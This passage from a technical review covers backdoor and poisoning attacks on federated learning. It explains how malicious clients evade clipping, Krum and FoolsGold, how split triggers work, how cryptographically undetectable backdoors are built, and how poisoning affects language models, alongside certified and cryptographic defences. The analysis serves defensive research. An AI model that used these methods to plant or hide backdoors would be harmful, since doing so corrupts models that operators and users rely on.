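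The two groups' results are compatible because Sun and colleagues had fewer attackers per round, an easier main task and honest clients who corrected the backdoor. They called their version "weak" differential privacy, since they added far less noise than privacy needs. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* likewise reports that so little noise gives participants no reasonable privacy. The paper also covers local differential privacy, where each client adds noise to its own contribution. With ε = 3, accuracy on the EMNIST main task fell to 62%, compared with around 90% under clipping alone.

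### A certificate: CRFL

An experiment shows that a defence stopped the attacks somebody tried. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, wanted a proof that would cover every backdoor pattern up to a certain size. Their method changes what the server does during and after training:

1. The server averages the updates as usual.
2. It clips the global model itself, shrinking the whole list of weights to length ρ if it is longer. (Sun and colleagues clip each update instead.)
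3. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends out the noisy model for the next round.
4. After the last round it clips once more, then makes 1,000 copies of the model with fresh noise in each.
5. To classify an input, it runs all 1,000 copies and returns the label with the most votes.

The proof compares two training runs, one with the attacker's poisoned data and one with clean data. The runs produce different models, and adding random noise to each model gives a set of noisy copies that vote on the label. If the two models are close compared with the noise, their copies have similar distributions, so a label that wins by a wide margin in one set must also win in the other. The proof first bounds how far apart the two distributions can be for an attack of a given strength. It then calculates how far apart they can be before a given margin of votes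 no longer guarantees the same winner.

The result is a certified radius for each input. If R identical attackers strike together, the formula in the paper simplifies to

radius = σ / (R · L · a) · √( −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²) / (2P) )

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. L measures how much the gradient changes when a training example changes. The attack's strength, a, is the product of five numbers: the attacker's weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the share of poisoned examples in each batch. P is a factor of at most 1 that accounts for the honest rounds after the attack.

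The paper's experiment on handwritten digits has 20 clients, one of which is an attacker that scales its update by 10. The attacker takes 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and poisons 5 of every 100 images. With equal weights for all clients, a = 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075. The noise is σ = 0.01, L is about 4.1 and P is practically 1. An input with vote shares of 70% and 10% then has a certified radius of about 1.3. The backdoor pattern has length 0.1, well within that radius. With two attackers the radius halves, and with one attacker that scales by 100 instead of 10, it falls to 0.13.

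The certificate means the input gets the same label it would have got from a model trained without the poisoned data, provided the pattern the attacker added to its training examples is shorter than the radius. That label may still be wrong, so Xie and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of inputs whose label is both certified and correct.

The guarantee holds only if all attackers strike in the same round and train honestly afterwards. It also requires assumed values for the number of attackers and their scaling factor. The proof needs a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global one, so the experiments use logistic regression instead of deep neural networks. The value of L in the experiments covers changes to an example's features but not to its label, although the attackers changed both. The theorem allows for changed labels if one works out a suitable L.

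In theory, the radius grows without limit as honest training continues, because P shrinks towards zero. It didn't grow in the experiments, which Xie and colleagues attributed to numerical issues. This happened because the clipping length was set to at least 200 times the noise level, and at that ratio each honest round multiplies P by a number almost indistinguishable from 1.

More noise gives larger radii but a less accurate model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy, while plain averaging and clipping each update both reached 86.6%. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a radius of 4.5 and 76.8% accuracy for its own method in a test with 20 clients and three attackers, compared with a radius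 of 0.15 and 71.6% accuracy for CRFL.

Another approach trains many separate global models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote of their predictions, so a few malicious clients can corrupt only a few votes. This directly certifies how many malicious clients the method can tolerate, but Xie and colleagues point out that it requires training hundreds of models. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, it reached 74.2%.

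### Checking a length that the server cannot see

The server cannot clip individual updates under secure aggregation, which hides them from it. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request. Sun and colleagues suggested that clients could prove the length of their updates cryptographically, but left open how to do this efficiently. Lycklama and colleagues later built RoFL, a system that uses such proofs.

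Each client first sends a commitment to every number in its update, which hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. For a number w and a mask r, the client sends gʷhʳ and gʳ, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to work out an exponent from its power. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so when the server multiplies all the clients' commitments, it gets a commitment to the sum of their numbers. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the masks, which it uses to remove h, leaving g raised to the sum of the updates. The server can find this sum by searching because it is small enough.

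The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the simpler version, the statement is that every number in the update lies within a fixed range. To limit the Euclidean length, the client must prove that the squares of its numbers add up to less than the square of the bound. With that proof alone, some large updates could pass, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 101, the squares of the update (10, 1) would add up to 101, which counts as zero. RoFL therefore also requires the range proof for each number. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

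The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers, proving the Euclidean bound took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one. Each client had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update. Checking took the server about 20 seconds per client.

With the range version, the server can save time by checking only a random selection of numbers, which it picks after the clients have committed to their updates. This cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9, but it assumes that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. The shortcut doesn't work for the Euclidean bound, because a single oversized number can make the sum wrap around. For that bound, Lycklama and colleagues compress the updates instead. On a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 weights, a round then took 208 seconds, compared with 21 for ordinary secure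 aggregation, and accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

All of these defences weaken as the attacker's share of clients grows, and researchers disagree about what share is realistic. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call 50 attackers in a round of 1,000 a realistic threat, because federated learning is supposed to work with untrusted devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical maximum far lower, at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only corrupt training data and 0.01% for one who can edit updates. These limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions with experts rather than measurements.

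Their argument is about cost. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them, as some papers assume, would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate. The attacker would then have to break into the phones' software, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. A team capable of this could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of the phones, but could probably control the server too.

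If 0.01% of all clients are malicious and each round selects 1,000 clients at random, an attacker is selected once every ten rounds on average. Fifty attackers will practically never be selected in the same round, so the 2018 test of differential privacy lies far outside this range. Model replacement without clipping is just within it, because the eight clients that sufficed on Reddit were 0.01% of the total. Lycklama and colleagues argue similarly for clipping, saying that an attacker will probably be selected at least once, but that taking part in round after round would require more than 1% of clients, which they put at hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

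Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly tested untargeted poisoning. Under plain averaging, attackers controlling 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%. When the server used clipping or another robust rule, even attackers controlling 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. These results apply only partly to backdoors, because honest clients' training on ordinary inputs counteracts an untargeted attack but does little against a backdoor on inputs those clients rarely hold.

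The cost argument also assumes that every malicious client is a real device. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) considers an attacker who registers fake clients instead. Its estimates work out at $1 per fake client and $100 per compromised one. The server had about 3,400 honest clients and clipped updates. Adding 179 fake clients, or 5% of the total, cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The same share of compromised clients cost $17,000 and lowered it by 3.0 points. With 1,458 fake clients, or 30%, accuracy fell by 17 points. This attack was also untargeted. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider keeps fake accounts out, and say that a provider who can't should fix that before deploying federated learning. The advice is sensible, but it means the low ceilings depend on account security. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a recent method for robust voting, covers both fake and compromised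 clients but still treats a backdoor planted by model replacement as the main threat.

In a consortium of 20 hospitals, one compromised hospital is already 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards are a reason to expect fewer attacks, but they don't limit the damage if one happens.

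### Clipping and noise in Google's keyboard

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google released its first keyboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, for next-word prediction in Spanish. By 2023 it required differential privacy for all new federated training of Gboard's language models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models.

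The settings are meant to protect privacy, but they also restrict attackers. For the British English model, Xu and colleagues chose a clipping bound of 5, with at least 6,500 phones per round. One phone whose update is within the bound can therefore shift the average update by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. Before the server divides by the number of phones, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 35, seven times the bound. Adjusting the bound automatically during training worked for British English, but the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds, and they found a fixed bound more robust.

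A timer on each phone also limits how often the phone takes part in training. For the Spanish model, a 24-hour timer kept any one phone's turns at least 313 rounds apart, which would allow about ten turns in 3,000 rounds. This makes an attack spread over many rounds harder for anyone with few devices, as long as the timer still works on the compromised phones.

Clipping has the same weakness, because in the published algorithm each phone clips its own update. Without secure aggregation, the server sees each update and can clip it again. Xu and colleagues trained two of the models with secure aggregation, which prevents this. Their privacy analysis assumes a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer private data, and it does not require phones to prove that they clipped. Proofs like RoFL's could show that they did, but the size of these proofs grows with the model. Gboard's smallest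 word predictor has 2.4 million weights, so without compression each phone would have to upload nearly 700 megabytes per round.

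## 2020: backdoors on rare but genuine inputs

Clipping limits how much an attacker can change the model in each round. Honest clients' updates can then undo the change, but only if some of their data contradicts the backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, Hongyi Wang and colleagues therefore chose backdoors that almost no honest client's data would contradict. The subtitle is a reply to Sun and colleagues' paper, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*

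### Edge cases

Let P(x) be the probability of an input x under the clients' data. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if P(x) ≤ p for every input x in it, where p is small but greater than zero. The attacker chooses the labels. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than inputs that occur rarely.

Taken literally, this definition covers too much, since any particular photograph has a tiny probability, so an input has to be rare compared with others. To estimate that, they run ordinary images through a trained classifier, record the numbers in one of its last layers, and fit a mixture of normal distributions to them, one for each class. Inputs whose numbers fall where the mixture has a low density are edge cases. By this measure, digits from old Swedish church records were far less probable than those in MNIST, the standard collection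 of handwritten digits.

They assembled five edge-case sets by hand:

| Training data | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | people in traditional Cretan dress | a randomly chosen class |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
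| Reddit posts | 80,000 | openings of sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

These are semantic backdoors, like the green cars of 2018. An honestly trained model would normally get such inputs right. The sets are small. The planes came from 245 photographs, 49 of them for testing, and the Athens test used the same text the attacker trained on. Success in these tests may therefore not carry over to new cases.

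### Getting past the defences

In the data-poisoning version of the attack, the malicious client follows the training instructions but mixes mislabelled rare examples into its ordinary data. The backdoor stayed weak when there were too few rare examples, and Wang and colleagues think this is one reason data poisoning had failed in earlier work.

In the model-poisoning version, the client also trains with projected gradient descent, periodically pulling its model back to within a set distance of the global model so that its update is small enough to avoid clipping. The client can combine this with model replacement by staying even closer to the global model during training, so that the update is still within the limit after scaling.

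In most experiments, one attacker took part every ten rounds. With ten clients per round, 1% of all updates were malicious. The runs started from partly trained models, such as one with 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they provide little evidence about attacks at the beginning of training.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, the digits and the tweets against clipping and three rules that compare updates with one another. Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The model-poisoning versions got past all four defences. Krum could even help the attacker, because when it picks the malicious update, that update alone determines the new global model, so the attacker achieves model replacement without scaling the update.

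Data poisoning worked against clipping and RFA, though gradually, over a series of rounds. On CIFAR-10 it failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on the poisoned data produced updates with large norms. On the tweets it worked against Multi-Krum but not Krum.

These results favour the attacker because Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance limit to suit the defence, whereas a real attacker may not know which defence the server uses. They report the success rates only as curves, so exact rates have to come from later benchmarks.

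They also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10 from one to ten of the 200 clients (0.5% to 5%). With fewer attackers, planting the backdoor took longer but still worked if training went on long enough. Overall, they estimate that 0.5% to 1% of clients is enough. This is at least five times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning in a large phone network.

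### When honest clients hold the same inputs

Some real clients probably have pictures of an airline's planes, even if a benchmark has none. Wang and colleagues therefore gave some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In one test, the attacker kept half of the examples and about 2% of honest clients split the rest. In another, the attacker kept a tenth and about 5% of honest clients split the rest. The attack weakened on every task as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half.

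A rough count for CIFAR-10 suggests why. In one test, about four honest clients (2% of the total) each hold an eighth of the rare images. Over ten rounds, the server picks about two of them and picks the attacker once. The attacker trains on half of the rare images and the honest clients together train on a quarter, so the false labels outweigh the correct ones. In the other test, about ten honest clients hold rare images, and the server picks five of them over ten rounds. Those five together train on 45% of the images, while the attacker trains on 10%.

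The attacker needs a kind of input on which its own examples outweigh everyone else's, so the more often it takes part in training, the less rare that input has to be.

### Whom the filters exclude

A server that rejects unusual updates will also reject those from honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest CIFAR-10 clients correctly labelled Southwest planes and counted how often the server used each client's update. Under Krum, the server never used their updates. Under Multi-Krum, it used them only when several of these clients took part in the same round. Adding noise to the global model suppressed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, more so on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones.

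In another experiment, about 90 honest clients held random parts of CIFAR-10, and one of them also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the accuracy on the worst-served client's data by that on the best-served client's data. Krum blocked the backdoor but also rejected the client with the WOW planes. The model could not classify those planes correctly, so the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher but the backdoor succeeded. The example is extreme because the WOW planes made up more than half of that client's data, given that an even split of CIFAR-10 provides only about 550 images per client.

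Some federated systems give more weight to clients the model serves badly, which makes this conflict worse. *FUSE* (2026) studies a scheme in which each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss. If that power is 1, a client with a loss of 2 scales its update four times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. A server that checks only the length of updates cannot distinguish such a client from an attacker who has scaled up an update. *FUSE* uses a small trusted dataset to estimate which mix of classes would explain each update, but the server must have such data.

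*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines which members of a small consortium lose out, using data divided as real hospitals hold it instead of the 20 to 100 artificial clients of standard tests. It points out that when a robust rule weights hospitals by their number of samples, its tolerance depends on the attacker's share of the data rather than the number of attackers. For example, a hospital with more than half of the data determines a weighted median by itself. Excluding a major hospital also deprives the model of that hospital's honest data, so the study separates this loss from the damage from the attack.

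### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that the problem goes beyond a few weak defences. According to their main theorem, if a network has adversarial examples, then under certain conditions a limited change to its weights would plant a backdoor. Under the same conditions, a network that is safe from such backdoors therefore has no adversarial examples. Since nobody had managed to rid networks of adversarial examples, they conclude that backdoors will be at least as hard to eliminate.

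The theorem covers fully connected networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer's weight matrix must have norm at most 1, so that no layer stretches its input. Suppose that for every rare input x in the edge-case set D, some change shorter than ε makes the network give the attacker's output. Then the attacker can replace the weights W of a single layer with new weights W′ so that the network gives the attacker's output on every x in D without any change to x, and gives the same outputs as before on the ordinary data. The new weights satisfy

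‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε · √|D| / ρ

where |D| is the number of rare inputs. To get ρ, write what the layer receives for each data point as a row of a matrix and take the smallest singular value of that matrix. It is close to zero when one row is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

In the proof, W′ must satisfy two conditions. The layer's output must stay the same on ordinary data, and on a rare input it must match what the old layer would have produced if the attacker had altered that input. The later layers then receive the same numbers as they would for the altered input, so they give the attacker's output. Both conditions are linear equations in the entries of W′, and the smallest solution gives the bound.

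For example, a layer with two inputs, one output and weights (1, 0) might receive (1, 0) for an ordinary input, and output 1, but receive (0, 1) for a rare input, and output 0. If the attacker alters the rare input so that the layer receives (0.3, 1), the output becomes 0.3, which we assume is enough to change the network's answer. Changing the weights to (1, 0.3) instead produces 0.3 on the unaltered rare input and still produces 1 on the ordinary one. This moves the weights by 0.3, which is exactly the bound because ρ is 1 here.

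The equations are guaranteed to have a solution only if no data point's row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires a layer with at least as many inputs as data points. The last layer of the paper's CIFAR-10 network has 512 inputs, but the training set has 50,000 images.

Much of the proof also depends on this condition. When it holds, an attacker can choose W′ so that the layer treats each rare plane like some ordinary truck, even without adversarial examples. Adversarial examples only guarantee that a small change to the weights is enough. A small change helps the attacker against clipping, but the theorem does not show that a malicious client would find it by training, or that the backdoor would work on rare inputs outside the set D.

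A network without adversarial examples is not necessarily safe from backdoors, and the evidence is mixed on whether robustness to adversarial examples helps. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several experiments in which making models robust to adversarial examples left them more vulnerable to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that training on adversarial examples can protect against backdoors, depending on the kind of alteration used. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers for triggers that nobody had planted. For one type of trigger, the success rate was 20% on a model trained against changes of size 1 and 60% on a model trained against changes of size 3.

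### How hard is it to check a network?

Wang and colleagues also consider a defender who has a ReLU network f and a function g that gives the right answer for every input. They prove that deciding whether f and g agree on all inputs with entries between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network f. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. For each of the m clauses, it computes 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. It adds these up, subtracts m − 1, and outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. With three clauses, satisfying all of them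 gives 3 − 2 = 1, while satisfying two gives 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't matter, because moving each one to the nearer end never lowers the output. If g is zero everywhere, then f differs from g somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution.

This is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that is right about every network, unless 3-SAT can be solved quickly, but the hard cases are networks built to encode logic puzzles. It doesn't show that an ordinary network trained on photographs is hard to check, just as software can solve many practical 3-SAT problems quickly although the general problem is NP-hard. The proof also counts any disagreement with g as a backdoor, including an accidental error. Real defenders have no such g, and they want to find only planted behaviour.

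Wang and colleagues also argue that a search guided by gradients will miss a backdoor in a tiny region. Their example compares the zero function with a single unit that outputs a positive number only when the average of an input's coordinates exceeds a threshold. Outside that region both functions are flat, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. In the printed proof, they set the threshold at ½ and call the region exponentially small, but about half of all inputs have an average above ½. The argument works with a higher threshold. At ¾, with 1,000 coordinates, the region contains less than one part in 10⁵⁴ of all inputs. Even then, a defender who inspects the unit's weights can see where the region is.

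### Spare capacity

Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor was easier to plant when they doubled the width of their image network's convolutional layers, and harder when they halved it. Their tweet classifier showed the same pattern. Smaller networks were also worse at the main task, which is a drawback of shrinking the model as a defence.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this link for binary classifiers. The attacker chooses a patch, which changes an input without changing its true class. The attacker applies the patch to random examples of one class, labels them as the other class and adds them to the training set. The learner then picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed family.

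The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way while agreeing with the true classifier on real data with probability 1. An attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the allowed patches can produce. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

For linear classifiers with d features whose data varies in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the two-feature model, where x₂ is always zero, that gives 2 − 1 = 1. If the data instead fills a solid region, linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity. More flexible families can have capacity even then. For example, if the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true class changes s times along the line, and the family allows up to d changes, the capacity is at least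 (d − s)/2, rounded down. This is because mislabeling a single point uses two changes, and a single point has probability zero.

The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny fraction of the training set. This result depends on a learner that fits as much of the data as it can. A federated client can add mislabelled examples, but federated averaging is not such a learner, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues' mislabelled sandals had no effect. The attacker in the theorem also knows the true classifier and the data distribution, which a client can only estimate. Spare capacity in a shared network therefore makes a backdoor possible but doesn't ensure that one client can plant it.

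Manoj and Blum also show that a defender who knows which patches are possible, and can train against all of them, will either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or discover that somebody has corrupted the data. But a defender who doesn't know what is rare about the attacker's chosen inputs can't list what to train against.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The hardness result for 3-SAT leaves open whether anyone can hide a backdoor in a network that people would use in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) approached this question through cryptography. The attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the dishonest supplier can get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount.

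One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, takes over the output. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from the original. Even someone who can read the weights cannot find an input on which the two models differ, although the construction does not hide the signature check from them.

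The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, where the first layer computes cosines with random weights and only the output layer learns. The attacker runs the training honestly but draws the random weights from a special distribution. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and therefore the classification. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers assume are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

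A federated client doesn't have the powers that these attackers need. Adding the signature circuit changes the network's design, which the server fixes. The server also chooses the random weights at the start of training, and the proof doesn't cover later averaging with other clients' updates. A malicious server, or whoever supplied a pre-trained starting model, would come much closer to having these powers. The guarantee also covers only the finished model, while a federated server may see each client's update. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not be undetectable in their sense.

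Later work has strengthened the constructions, but the attacker still needs just as much control. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned the cosine version into working code. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note a weakness in that version, because someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Their own backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output in certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer. Finding such pairs without the key is infeasible under standard assumptions, and even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered weights from honest ones. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend provable hiding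 to pre-trained image classifiers. Their attacker sets the final weights, and they measure how well the backdoor is hidden by comparing the model with a clean one that has added noise.

A defender who can't rely on detection can try to disable backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works if the trigger is a change much smaller than the noise, but not if the trigger is something like a Southwest plane, which is still recognizable in a noisy picture. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses regularities in the correct answers instead. If the right answer is a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the defender can pick r at random and never has to run the model on the suspicious x. The proofs cover data whose labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or one other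 special kind of function, which is far from ordinary image recognition.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses when defence is possible if the trigger is a random input. Defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it when computation is unlimited. When computation is limited, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to disguise how a program works. An edge-case attacker chooses its inputs deliberately, so the positive results do not necessarily protect against it.

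Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker closer to a federated client, who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker cannot hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a close copy of the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a rule that depended on one secret position in the text became easier to recover as the attack became more successful. When the secret rule was hard to learn in the cryptographic sense, both the attack and the recovery did no better than chance.

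The result applies to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender already has examples of triggers. A federated server that holds no data would probably have none until something went wrong. The result also does not apply if a malicious client edits its weights directly.

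## 2020 onwards: splitting a trigger among several attackers

An attacker who controls several clients can have them all train on the same trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, proposed dividing the trigger among them instead. In their distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of a pattern, and the attacker later puts the whole pattern on the inputs it wants the model to get wrong. No client ever trains on the whole pattern. (Chulin Xie also led the later work on the CRFL certificate.)

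On CIFAR-10, the pattern is four white bars arranged two by two in the top left corner of the image. Each bar is one pixel high and six pixels wide. Four clients each add one bar to 5 of every 64 training images and label those images "bird".

A simplified model shows how the pieces can add up. Suppose a network sums the evidence for "bird" and answers "bird" when the total passes 0.5. Each attacker trains until its own bar scores 1. If four of the ten clients in every round are attackers, averaging leaves each bar with a score of 0.1 after one round and 0.19 after two. The whole pattern then scores 0.76, so the network answers "bird", although each bar alone is well below the threshold.

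### Stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect?

Xie and colleagues compared the split attack with one in which a single attacker used the whole pattern. They tested both on three image datasets and a set of loan records. In the loan records, the trigger was a combination of unusually high values in six features.

In one test, the attackers took part in every round, and the split attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets. In another, each attacker submitted a single scaled-up update. On MNIST, the four attackers did this in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker did it in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split backdoor still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's.

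The claim that the split attack is stealthy rests mainly on tests against RFA, which combines client updates using their geometric median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the split attack reached an attack success rate of 92% by round 30, while a single attacker reached 3%.

Many variants followed. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 14 clients a different incomplete combination of four trigger pieces. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) fitted the trigger's position to each image and needed fewer clients. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, 2022) and *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) extended split triggers to graph data, which consists of nodes and links. *DBA-DFL* (2025) extended them to networks without a central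 server, where success depends on the attackers' positions.

### Four attackers against one

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) identified a flaw in comparing the split attack with a lone attacker. The split attack not only divides the trigger but also uses more attackers.

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the number of altered pixels. On MNIST, each bar has 4 pixels and each attacker marks 20 images in a batch of 64. With one batch per attacker, the split attack alters 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 pixels, and the lone attacker, who puts all four bars on each image, alters 20 × 16 = 320. But the split attack poisons 80 images instead of 20 and submits four updates instead of one. In the simplified model, four attackers who all train on the whole pattern bring its score to 0.4 after one round and 0.64 after two, so they also succeed in the second round, while a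 lone attacker needs seven rounds.

In the original results on MNIST, FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers about as much weight as it gave the lone attacker, so their combined weight was 3.98 against 1.00. Xie and colleagues attribute the split attack's better performance to this larger combined weight.

They also tried a more even comparison in an appendix, where the lone client attacked four times with a quarter of the poisoned images in each batch. The split attack did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the whole trigger did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. In a second test, which cut the lone client's dataset to a quarter for each update, the split backdoor lasted longer. They considered the first test not totally fair because the lone client got four turns while each client in the split attack got one. That objection is reasonable,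 but it concerns how often a client can attack and doesn't show that dividing the trigger helps.

Later work didn't settle the matter. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated attacks by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers. Twelve of the 19 did not report what happened to the backdoor after the attack stopped. *Beyond Traditional Threats* matched pixels again, but it used 14 attackers, so comparing it with a four-client split is uneven in the same way.

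### The paired experiment

To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues added the missing case, in which four attackers all use the whole trigger. They ran 875 training runs in total, most of them with these three versions:

- one attacker with the whole trigger;
- four attackers with the whole trigger;
- four attackers with one piece each.

Each round, the server picked ten of 100 clients with non-IID data and averaged their updates. The versions in each comparison used the same clients, data and selection order. The two versions with four attackers also submitted the same number of malicious updates, trained on the same number of poisoned images. The attack lasted 200 rounds when the server picked attackers at random, or 20 rounds when they took part every time. In both cases, 100 honest rounds followed. Attackers did not scale their updates in the main experiment. Each configuration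 ran with five random seeds.

For CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, and random selection, the average success rates of the whole pattern were:

| Attackers and trigger | End of the attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

The middle row shows that the extra attackers account for all of the 35-point gain between the first and last rows by the end of the attack. Without that row, the gain would appear to come from splitting the trigger.

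Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every seed of every configuration where they tested this, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When they tuned the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

Tuning changed the result on the small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The split attack at first trailed the whole-trigger attack by as much as 56 points. Lian and colleagues had set the number of local training passes to two, the smallest value that worked for the whole trigger, but this was often too few for the pieces. When they chose the best of two, four or six passes for each version, the split attack did slightly better.

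They also approximated the original test with scaled, one-off updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor kept 8.5 points more than one injected once by a lone attacker, reproducing the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than the lone attacker. A lone attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so persistence in this test came from the number of injections.

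The 14 combinations in *Beyond Traditional Threats* did somewhat better. When both versions used 14 attackers, the combinations beat the whole trigger by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST after 100 honest rounds. Using 14 attackers instead of one added 58.2 and 83.4 points, respectively.

### Pieces that work alone

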